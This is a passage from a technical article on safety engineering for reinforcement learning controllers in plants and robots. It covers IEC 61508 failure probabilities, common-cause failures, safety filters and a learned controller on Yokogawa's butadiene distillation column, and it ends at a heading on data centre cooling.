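# Safety envelopes, fault tolerance and risk in reinforcement learning control of industrial plants and robots

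## How engineers define failure, risk and safe operation

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A computer program sends commands to a machine, or more often to a simulation of one, receives a numerical score for what happens, and changes its behaviour until the score stops improving. Engineers have used the method on distillation columns, data centre cooling plants, fusion experiments, aircraft and walking robots. The resulting controller is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers what the network will do in a situation that was not in its training.

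Most of the safety engineering for industrial plants and robots is decades older than learned controllers. Reliability engineers calculate how often protective equipment will fail. Control engineers work out which conditions a machine can still recover from and how to keep it running with a broken part. A learned controller has to fit into these practices, and it fits some much better than others.

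### Hazard, risk and the safety function

Much of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electronic safety equipment in any industry. Its volume of definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from unacceptable risk", so something can be safe and still carry some risk. How much risk is tolerable depends on what a society accepts in a given context.

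*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture notes by Lundteigen and Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a storage tank as its example. An ordinary control system regulates the filling. If its valve opens at the wrong moment, the tank overflows, so the plant adds a second level sensor, a second logic unit and a shutdown valve used only to stop the inflow when the level gets too high. Stopping the inflow is a safety function, which is an action that brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. An interlock is a simpler device for the same purpose, a hard-wired or separately programmed rule that blocks equipment at a limit.

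Plants combine several such layers of protection. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* lists alarms, pressure relief devices, fire walls and evacuation procedures as possible layers, as well as the ordinary control system. Two layers count as independent only if their designers can show that no single cause could disable both.

A learned policy naturally belongs in the ordinary control system. IEC's reference point is the combined risk from the equipment and that control system, with no protection added, and the reduction the plant needs is measured from there. Suppose the ordinary controller would let the tank overflow once in ten years, and the owner and regulator accept one overflow in 10,000 years. The safety function then has to make overflows a thousand times less frequent, so it may fail at most once in every thousand times the plant needs it.

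The tank has a simple safe state, with the valves shut and nothing moving. IEC notes that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the equipment. Examples are an aircraft in flight and a robot standing on two legs. Cutting the power protects people from most factory machinery, but with these machines it is a hazard.

### Random and systematic failures

A fault is a defect in a part or a design, and a failure is the loss of a required function that may follow from it. A cracked seal is a fault, and the pump fails when the leak gets so bad that it can no longer pump as required. Rausand adds in *System Reliability Theory* that a failure happens at a moment, while a fault lasts. A design error can give a machine a fault from its first day, even though nothing has broken. Rausand calls this a systematic fault.

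The distinction between random and systematic causes matters more for learned controllers than any other in the standard. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation such as corrosion or fatigue. Nobody can predict when a given sensor will fail, but the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling industry glossary entry, notes that the failure rate may be predictable. A probability calculation needs only the rate. If an operator runs 10,000 identical sensors for a year and 88 fail, the rate is about one failure per million hours.

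A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors will remove it. If the part is replaced with an identical one, the fault will return. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, classify software faults as systematic because software does not wear out. A badly trained policy is also a systematic fault, since given the same inputs it will issue the same bad command, or draw from the same bad range of commands, every time.

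The IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It allows a manufacturer who has met all the requirements of the standard to treat the numerical target as achieved, even though nobody has measured that probability. The value of that claim depends on whether the prescribed working methods keep design errors out, and those methods were developed on software that engineers write line by line.

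The boundary between random and systematic failure is not always clear. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Morgan (2018) called the IEC's definition of random hardware failure incomplete, giving the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory when no part has obviously degraded. A flawed policy also arguably has a failure rate for a fixed mix of situations, since those that trigger the flaw occur more or less at random. But a different raw material may change that rate tenfold, even if the network's parameters stay the same. A sensor's failure rate also changes with heat and vibration, but engineers can look for field records from similar conditions, and none exist for a newly trained network.

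Reliability calculations also distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones, and detected failures from undetected ones. A safe failure leaves the protection able to act, or makes it act needlessly. For example, if a level sensor sticks at "full", the filling stops and the owner loses some production. A sensor that sticks at "half full" has failed dangerously. A technician can repair it within hours if the equipment's own diagnostics detect the failure. Otherwise the failure stays hidden until someone performs a proof test, which is a deliberate check of the whole function, or until the tank overfills. These dangerous undetected failures dominate most reliability estimates.

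### Failure mode analysis and fault trees

Engineers look for potential failures from two directions. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts. For each component, the analyst records its function, the ways it can fail, the causes of each failure, the effects on the rest of the system, how serious those effects are and whether anyone would notice the failure. In *FMECA*, Lundteigen and Rausand trace the technique to a United States military procedure from November 1949 and describe it as the most widely used reliability technique in early product design.

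An analyst builds a fault tree by putting the unwanted event at the top and asking what could cause it, joining causes with "and" where all must occur and with "or" where any one is enough. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, draw a small tree for two pressure sensors that both fail to report high pressure. The sensors might fail separately, which takes two events. A single event could also be enough, since solids might plug the pipe tap that both sensors share, or a technician might miscalibrate them both.

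The minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident. This tree has three: the pair of separate sensor failures, the plugged tap, and the miscalibration. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, if the cut sets have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the probability of the top event is at most 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…. When the cut set probabilities are small, this bound is approximately their sum.

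Both techniques are only as good as the analyst's list of possible failures. A valve can fail in only a few ways, mainly by sticking open, sticking shut or leaking. For a neural network, the analyst can write "issues a wrong command", but cannot list the inputs that would cause this failure or assign it a rate. Some accidents also happen while every part is working as designed, and a search for broken parts is likely to miss them.

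### The probability of failure on demand

For a protective device that waits for an emergency, the usual measure is the average probability of failure on demand: the chance that the device is already dead when the plant calls on it. Take a level sensor with λ = 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, and let the owner test it every τ = 8,760 hours, that is, once a year. The probability that the sensor has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt while that product is small. It starts at zero, climbs to λτ just before the next test, and averages

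λτ/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³.

Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret the same number as the fraction of time during which the protection is missing. Here that is about 38 hours a year, and nobody knows when those hours occur. The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant and that each test finds every fault and leaves the sensor as good as new. Testing twice as often halves the result.

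IEC sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a tenfold band of failure probability. Rausand gives them as follows.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
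| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

IEC does not allow a single safety system to be credited with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁵ on demand or a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, because it considers that relatively complex equipment cannot yet do better. IEC's 2025 draft of a third edition keeps both limits and repeats the statement about systematic failures. The new edition also clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence. The vote on it closed on 13 November 2026, when the 2010 edition was still the published one (IEC, 2026).

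The sensor's failure probability of 4.4 × 10⁻³ lies in the SIL 2 band, but the standard also bases the level on the device's architecture. According to Rausand, a complex device without a redundant channel qualifies for no level if fewer than 60% of its random hardware failures are either safe or detected.

The right-hand column covers functions that the plant needs more than once a year, or more than twice per proof test. A new controller can move a function from one column to the other. With one demand every ten years, the single sensor would let the tank overflow about once in 2,300 years, ignoring failures of the logic and the valve. If a learned policy saves money by running the tank nearer its rim and triggers the protection every month, a failed sensor will meet a demand within weeks, long before the annual test. Nearly every sensor failure then leads to an overflow, about once in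 114 years. The sensor is unchanged, but on the hourly scale its failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour falls just inside SIL 1.

### Why a second sensor helps less than expected

The obvious improvement is a second sensor, wired so that either one can stop the filling. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are dead at time t is (λt)², and the average over the year is (λτ)²/3 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 170 times better than one sensor. (Squaring the single-sensor average gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low. Both sensors are at their most doubtful together, just before the annual test.)

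Independence is a large assumption. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several parts meant to back each other up, like the plugged tap in the fault tree. The usual way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It treats a fraction β of each sensor's failures as shared, and supposes that a shared failure kills all the sensors at once. Rausand and Lundteigen give the result for two sensors:

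[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

With β at 5%, the first term is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, nine tenths of which comes from the shared cause. Adding the second sensor therefore makes the arrangement 18 times better, not 170 times as in the independent calculation. A third sensor would barely change the total, because the second term does not depend on the number of sensors.

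The pair's failure probability therefore depends largely on β, which is hard to estimate. A checklist in IEC 61508 gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, but Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that its questions are ambiguous and its scores unexplained. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested a β of 15% for process transmitters, the instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, compared with 6% in the industry's 2013 handbook. Using 15% instead of 6% in the formula above raises the pair's failure probability from 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate is based on 112 dangerous undetected failures among 1,746 transmitters, and shared failures varied greatly between installations, so 15% is only a rough average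 for that industry. Still, the study's values for every equipment group were around twice the handbook's or higher.

Parts fail together because they share something, such as a design, a location, a maintenance crew or software. Two computers running the same trained policy also share any flaw in its training, so β is 1 for such flaws. The second computer protects only against the first one breaking down.

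Lundteigen and Rausand add up the failure probabilities of sensors, logic and final elements such as valves, because the function fails if any one of them fails. If two excellent sensors are paired with a single valve that has the same failure rate as the original sensor, the failure probability of the whole function is slightly above 4.4 × 10⁻³.

### Permitted states and recoverable states

Reliability calculations describe equipment that works or has failed. Control theory deals with how a working machine moves. Its central term is the state, the set of variables that suffices to describe a system now and predict what it does next. For a cart rolling along a floor, position and speed will do. A feedback controller measures the state over and over and computes each command from the latest measurement, which lets it correct for disturbances it did not foresee. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in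 *The Safety Filter*, a review of safe control methods, write the motion as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ),

where x is the state at step k, u the command, and d a disturbance that gathers up wind, motor wear and the errors of the model itself.

Control engineers have traditionally required stability first, meaning that the system returns to its intended state after a disturbance. Safety is a separate property. A level controller that always brings a tank back to its target level is stable, but it is unsafe if the tank overflows on the way. A robot vacuum cleaner that wanders indefinitely without touching anything is safe, although it is unstable in this sense because it never settles.

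To define safety precisely, the designer specifies which states count as failure, such as contact with a wall. A constraint requires the system to avoid these states, and the permitted set contains every state that satisfies all the constraints. A permitted state can still be unsafe, because failure may already be unavoidable. Suppose a cart's brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. From speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so at 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres. If it is moving towards a wall at that speed and is 1.5 metres away, it is still in the permitted set, but no command can prevent the collision.

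The recoverable set contains only the states from which some available sequence of commands keeps the system within its limits from then on. For the cart, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/2. Hsu and colleagues call this kind of set a safe set. They give the example of a drone that is outside the set because it is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

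A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some command leads to a next state that is also in the set. The same is then true at the next state, and so on without end, so engineers can verify "from then on" by checking one step from each state instead of infinitely many future moments. For the cart, the command is full braking.

Small sets with this property are easy to find. A robot that stands still in a static room will never hit anything, but Hsu and colleagues point out that it may not satisfy its buyer. The largest such set is the useful one. The standard numerical method for finding it lays a grid over the state space, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. A walking robot has several times that many, so designers settle for smaller sets or approximations.

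A robust safety guarantee rules out catastrophe as long as disturbances stay within a stated size. A wet floor that halves the cart's braking could exceed that limit. A probabilistic guarantee covers only a stated share of what may happen, say 99.9%, so it permits an occasional catastrophe even when all its assumptions are correct.

Operators usually work with a safety envelope, the range of operating states within which a controller may run. The envelope's limits have to lie inside the recoverable set. If they followed the edge of the permitted set instead, the cart could reach a state where failure is unavoidable while still inside the envelope.

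A safety filter applies the same idea to each command. It passes the policy's command if the next state remains recoverable and otherwise alters or replaces it, often with the output of a simple, well-understood backup controller. Runtime assurance is the general practice of monitoring a system in operation and intervening, instead of proving the main controller correct beforehand. Hsu and colleagues show that engineers can design an ideal filter without considering the task and train the policy without considering safety. This separation is attractive when the policy is a neural network that is hard to inspect, but safety then depends on the filter's model, sensors and backup controller. For most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute the ideal filter.

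### Passive and active fault tolerance

Fault tolerance is the ability to keep performing a required function, perhaps less well, after a part has failed. If the cart has two brakes and one fails, it slows half as quickly and needs 4 metres instead of 2 to stop from 2 metres per second. The recoverable set therefore shrinks, even though the wall and the limit stay the same.

In the passive approach, engineers design one fixed controller that copes with every fault on their list. The cart always drives as though it had only one brake. At 4 metres from the wall it keeps to 2 metres per second, although a healthy cart could safely travel at 2.8. It is slower every day, even if a brake never fails. But the controller copes with a listed fault from the moment it occurs, without needing an alarm or diagnosis that could be late or wrong. This protection does not extend to faults missing from the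 list.

In the active approach, a monitor detects a discrepancy between what the machine does and what it should do, a diagnosis identifies which part has failed and how badly, and the system then reconfigures itself by switching to a controller designed for that condition. This lets a healthy cart use its full speed. The weak point is time, because a cart moving at 2.8 metres per second travels 28 centimetres for each tenth of a second spent on detection. But a monitor that reacts too quickly raises false alarms, each of which puts a healthy machine into a degraded mode.

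Faster diagnosis does not always help. If one brake fails when the cart is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 2.8 metres per second, the remaining brake needs 8 metres to stop it, so even an instant, perfect diagnosis would come too late. An active design must therefore limit the cart's speed wherever a brake failure would otherwise make a collision unavoidable. It improves on the passive design farther from the wall, where there is room to detect the fault and slow down.

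Learned controllers do not fit neatly into the division between passive and active fault tolerance. A common method is to simulate random part failures and train one network to handle them all, which looks passive. If the network also receives the last second or so of sensor readings, it can change its behaviour after a fault much as an active system would, but it may not produce an explicit diagnosis that an engineer could test separately.

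### Policies, rewards and the simulation gap

In reinforcement learning the controller is called a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands. After each command the designer's scoring rule returns a reward, a number that might go up with distance walked or product purified and down with energy used. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected total,

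J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E denotes the average over all the ways a run might go and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The discount has a side effect on safety. With γ at 0.99, a crash 500 steps ahead carries less than 1% of its full weight, and a robot that takes 50 commands a second gets through 500 steps in ten seconds.

Hsu and colleagues observe that a learner whose only safety signal is whether it has failed can learn to avoid failure only by failing, which makes training on the real machine impractical for many robots. So developers train in simulation, where a robot can fall a million times without damage. The difference between the simulator and the real machine is called the simulation gap. Friction, wiring delays, sensor noise and the flexing of a leg are all slightly wrong in the model, and a policy may score well partly because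 of such an error. Developers commonly vary the masses, frictions and delays at random during training so that the policy has to work across a range. This covers the kinds of variation they thought of. Any remaining error is a systematic fault shared by every machine that runs the policy.

A high average reward is the usual evidence that a policy is good, but it is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a fast policy for the cart earns 110 points on each completed run and nothing on the one run in a hundred when it crashes, while a cautious policy always earns 105. The fast policy averages 108.9, so training will favor it. The designer can subtract points for a crash, and any penalty above 390 gives the cautious policy the higher average. But if the fast policy crashes only once in 100,000 runs, the penalty has to be around half a million points, and a training session of 50,000 runs will more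 likely than not contain no crash, in which case the penalty is never applied.

Risk, as IEC defines it, is severity multiplied by probability, so it averages over outcomes as reward does. But reward combines production and harm in one sum, so enough extra product can offset a collision, whereas tolerable risk is a limit on harm alone. Hsu and colleagues accordingly treat performance as the quantity to optimise and safety as a condition that every acceptable policy must meet. Training methods that cap the average penalty for violations also separate performance from safety, but good runs can still mask a bad one in that average.

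If a system with a constant failure rate runs for N hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in continuous operation, therefore takes three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years. A thousand simulators running in parallel would accumulate those hours in about four months, but the resulting failure rate would apply to the simulator. Hsu and colleagues warn that many dangerous events are rare because they are extreme, so a statistical assessment misses them. Simulator builders have also had the least chance to measure these events.

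## A learned controller on a distillation column, inside conventional protection

Since early 2022, a reinforcement learning policy has set two valves on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, with conventional alarms, interlocks and shutdown equipment around it. Yokogawa, which makes control systems for the process industries, supplied the policy. According to Yokogawa (2023), no plant had formally adopted reinforcement learning for direct control before. This claim is based on a market research firm's search of public material.

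### The butadiene tower

Distillation separates liquids by boiling point. Heat at the bottom of a tall column vaporizes the more volatile substances, which rise and leave near the top. The product at Yokkaichi is butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so small disturbances can spoil the separation. Yokogawa's Kenji Hasegawa explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the column is heated by a boiler and by waste heat from other processes, which is cheap but varies in supply. Rain or snow can also cool the equipment suddenly.

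Much of the process was already automated, but on this tower an operator still adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials described the work in a talk, which Control Global reported in the Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

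The standard industrial controller, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loop, adjusts a valve according to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sets targets for the PID loops. Yokogawa (2022) says that PID cannot deal with several outside disturbances at once, and that APC responds poorly to rapid vaporisation and to large changes in raw material. Yokogawa had a new product to promote, but the plant's own staff support the point. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, they recall trying and failing to automate the valves with APC and with the distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that runs the plant. These failures do not prove that no conventional design could have worked on this column.

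### What the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It grew out of KDPP, a method for training robots. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, tested KDPP on a training rig in which water runs down through three tanks. The controller moves a valve above the top tank to keep the bottom tank 30% full. The delay between the valve and the bottom tank makes this hard to do by hand.

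Every two seconds the policy chose one of five moves: close the valve by 3 or 1 percentage points, leave it alone, or open it by 1 or 3. What the algorithm learns is an estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. The best achievable value of a state s satisfies

V\*(s) = max over π of Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) [r + γV\*(s′)],

where the sum runs over moves a and next states s′, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks move a, P is the probability that the move leads to s′, r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount. The value of being somewhere is thus the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next.

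A learner with little data can easily overreact to a few lucky results. Dynamic policy programming therefore penalises large changes to the policy, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its simplest form the update is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · e^(ηQ(s,a)),

where Q is the estimated total reward from making move a in state s, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose all five valve moves start at 20% and one of them looks better than the rest by one point. With η at 0.5 its probability rises to 29%, whereas a greedy learner would jump to 100%.

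The "kernel" is a formula for similarity between states. The algorithm estimates the value of a new state from the states in its training data, giving the most similar ones the most weight. This reduces the data it needs, but its estimates for states far from any in the training data are based on little evidence.

Takami and colleagues trained the policy on the real tanks, starting each trial with the bottom tank empty. After 30 trials of 200 moves, about four hours in all, the policy brought the level to within its settling band in 82 seconds, with almost no overshoot. A PID loop took 208 seconds but then averaged 29.96%, almost exactly on target, while the learned policy averaged 31.36% over ten repeated experiments. The policy needed four sets of sensor readings per move. With only one set, it never settled reliably, and its average level varied by about 12 points between experiments.

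The method is factorial because a whole plant has many more valves than the column's two. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten have nearly 9.8 million. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) splits the set of actions into factors. With one factor per valve, the learner compares each valve's five moves separately, so ten valves need 50 estimates per state. The valves then coordinate only through shared sensor readings and a shared reward, which can make learning harder when one valve's best move depends on what another is doing. Zhu and colleagues also used a faster approximation of the kernel to handle the large number of sensors. On a commercial simulator of a vinyl acetate plant, their method learned a stable policy that increased production without being given a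 model of the plant.

Yokogawa often cites the figure of 30 trials. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, attributes this figure partly to process knowledge built into the algorithm. It doesn't include the work of choosing settings such as η. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later paper on the same simulated plant, reports that this tuning takes up much of the time needed to get such an algorithm working.

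### What the reward can and cannot express

Most of the process knowledge goes in through the reward. For the water tanks, with L as the level in per cent, it was

R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|).

The controller earns 3 points per move for a tank on target and nothing for an empty one, and loses 4 for a completely full one. The formula treats a full tank as a large error in level and has no separate term for a spill, which is reasonable for water in a training centre.

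Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, quoted by Yokogawa, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning and attributes the butadiene column's stable operation to the process knowledge built into the reward. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa describes the general approach, in which engineers set boundaries for the controlled variables and a penalty accumulates as the process moves away from the desired outcome.

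Enough saved steam can still outweigh such a penalty. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints, which a controller may never break, as a major remaining challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. At Yokkaichi, engineers put the hard limits outside the policy.

The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a case file from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, translates the requirement "do not exceed the equipment's safe operating specifications" into a restriction on the range of the policy's outputs. This is weaker than the safety filter described earlier, which checks whether the next state is still recoverable. An output limit prevents extreme commands, but a level alarm or a trip is needed to catch a run of moderate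 commands that are wrong in the same direction, because the column can slowly fill while the valve stays within its permitted range.

### From simulator to closed loop

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Yokogawa built a simulated column from the plant's design information and trained the policy in the simulation.

Engineers then checked the policy against past and live plant data, asking whether its control was stable, what it would have done when problems occurred, whether the product would meet specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. The ministries' case file lists a year of real operating data for this test. According to Sakura, the team went back to training if the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Old data can test the policy only in part,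 because the records show how the column responded to the operators' valve settings. If the policy would have chosen different settings, the data that follow don't show how the column would have responded.

For the next six months, operators read the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This tested the policy on the real column, with a person checking every command. If adjustments were still made every 15 minutes, as before, the operators had about 17,500 chances to reject a recommendation. But when they rejected one, nobody found out how it would have affected the column. This stage also could not test adjustments faster than a person can type, and plant staff later remarked that the policy can adjust both valves at once, which a human cannot do.

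The team closed the loop only after this. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes the policy running on a separate computer that exchanged values with the DCS over a standard data link. Rule-based limits constrained the policy's output, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. The companies had also planned how to respond if the policy malfunctioned.

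Operators could stop the policy at any time. During the first weeks, several of them phoned a manager to ask whether they should, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Plant staff describe the fallback as a return to normal DCS operation. Since the DCS had never been able to control these two valves automatically, that presumably means a person adjusting them by hand. If so, the fallback depends on the operators' skill at manual control, which may fade if they go months without using it.

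### The run of 2022 and the years since

The demonstration had to last at least 30 days to count as a success. It ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022, 35 days (840 hours), and ended when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification.

Operation resumed after the shutdown and continued for a full year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. The policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff want to reach 2%. In March 2023 the companies announced the policy's formal adoption. Sakura said in 2026 that it had been in routine production for more than four years "without model-related problems".

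The most quoted benefit is a 40% cut in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions, compared with the steam that operators previously used to hold the level in this one column. The policy therefore recovered waste heat better than manual control did, but the figure does not measure the saving for the whole plant or the advantage over a newly designed conventional controller.

Yokogawa's accounts also differ over what happened at the 2022 shutdown. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified, and Donepudi and colleagues say it resumed without retraining. Yokogawa's customer story says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. The difference hardly affects the energy result, but it matters when counting hours of safe operation, because hours logged by an old version are weak evidence that a new one is safe.

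### Layers of protection analysis

A plant owner has to decide whether the equipment around such a controller is sufficient. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* relates the assessment of AI in Japanese plants to established hazard studies, in which engineers list possible deviations and their consequences. In layers of protection analysis, an analyst then estimates how often one of these accident scenarios would occur by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability that each protective layer fails to stop it.

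Take a column that could overfill and release flammable liquid. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from Yokkaichi. Suppose a control upset sends the level too high 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An operator fails to respond correctly to the high-level alarm one time in ten. An automatic trip, which shuts off the feed, fails one time in a hundred, and so does the relief valve. The accident frequency is

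0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per year.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the initiating event. Suppose the controller and the alarm use the same level sensor, and it sticks at the target value. Because of the false reading, the policy makes no correction as the column fills, and the alarm does not sound. For this scenario, the analyst gives the alarm no credit by setting its failure probability to 1.

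| | Failure probability of the layer | Events per year, separate sensors | Events per year, shared sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control upset | | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alarm and operator response | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Automatic trip | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

The accident becomes ten times more frequent, although no component has become less reliable. Removing all the credit is cautious, because sensor faults don't cause every upset. If they cause half, the frequency is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. If the trip also relied on that sensor, only the relief valve would remain, and the frequency would be 10⁻³ a year.

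IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety shutdown systems, lets an analyst claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a protective layer in the ordinary control system, so the alarm's 0.1 is the most favourable value allowed. An owner also may not assume that the control system causes dangerous upsets less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. If the control system starts the upset, only one further layer within it may count. In that case, an analyst could not claim a factor of ten for both the output limits on a learned policy and the DCS alarm.

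These limits apply to learned and conventional controllers alike, and they make it easier to introduce a learned one. The trip and the relief valve work however the policy chooses its commands, provided that their sensors and logic are separate and that they can handle the worst upset it could cause. But the calculation still needs a frequency for the controller's own upsets, and 0.1 a year is an assumption borrowed from conventional practice. The operator's 0.1 should also be reconsidered. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi said that with the policy running, the operator "did not need to do anything", whereas before, an operator responding to an alarm had probably touched the valves within the last 15 minutes.

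### What four years of operation can prove

The Yokkaichi record could in principle supply the missing frequency. Four years is about 35,000 hours. The 3/N rule for failure-free hours comes from setting e^(−λN), the probability of seeing no event in N hours at a constant rate λ, to 5%. Here it bounds the rate of dangerous upsets, with 95% confidence, at

3/35,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

That is 0.75 a year, or one dangerous upset every 16 months. For the 35-day run alone, the same calculation allows one every 12 days. Using 0.75 instead of 0.1 in the illustrative analysis raises the accident frequency to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year with separate sensors and 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year with a shared sensor.

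The true rate may well be far lower, but four years without a dangerous upset are weak evidence about such rare events. A controller that caused one every ten years on average would have a 67% chance of running four years without one, and a controller that caused them five times as often would still have a 14% chance. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lowest that IEC 61511 lets an owner assume for ordinary control, would take 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, of operation without a dangerous upset. The current model is unlikely to run that long, since the plant's staff are already working on its replacement.

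Even the bound of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ depends on generous assumptions. It assumes there were no dangerous upsets, whereas Sakura reported no *model-related* problems. If a faulty sensor had misled the policy and an interlock had stopped the column, plant staff might reasonably have blamed the sensor. The bound also requires that the policy, the equipment and the mix of disturbances stay the same. The column's operation through several winters and summers and daily changes in feed is good evidence about ordinary variation. But a disturbance with a 5% chance of occurring in any year has an 81% chance of not occurring in four years.

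A newly installed PID loop would also fail this standard, yet engineers trust one without waiting 34 years. It has only three main settings, and they can calculate from a model of the process how it will respond to a disturbance. They can also draw on decades of experience with similar loops, whereas FKDPP has little such history so far. Ten similar columns would accumulate 300,000 hours in under three and a half years, but their hours could be combined only if they ran the same policy under comparable conditions. Hours from Yokogawa's later project with the oil company Aramco would not count, because it used several learned agents together.

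An owner can learn more quickly by counting the smaller events that come before a dangerous upset, such as high-level alarms, commands stopped by the output limits and times when an operator switched the policy off. If alarms came once a month, a year of counts would give their rate to within about 30%, and a rise after a change of model or raw material would show up long before an accident did. Estimating the frequency of dangerous upsets from these counts still requires knowing how often an alarm develops into one, and with a shared sensor the worst cases would raise no alarm.

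## Learned control of data centre cooling

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the data centre's cooling plant has to remove. In a common design, chillers cool water, pumps carry it to units that blow cool air towards the servers, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. A conventional controller uses fixed rules to choose which machines to run and what target value, or setpoint, to give each one.

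At Yokkaichi, engineers could restrict the policy's output directly, because a program can check a valve position before sending it. Data centre operators care mostly about temperatures, which change minutes after a command. The controller therefore has to predict whether a command will overheat the servers, usually without an exact model of the plant. Several developers have trained neural networks to make that prediction, so the safety check is learned and can be wrong.

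### Google's system of 2018

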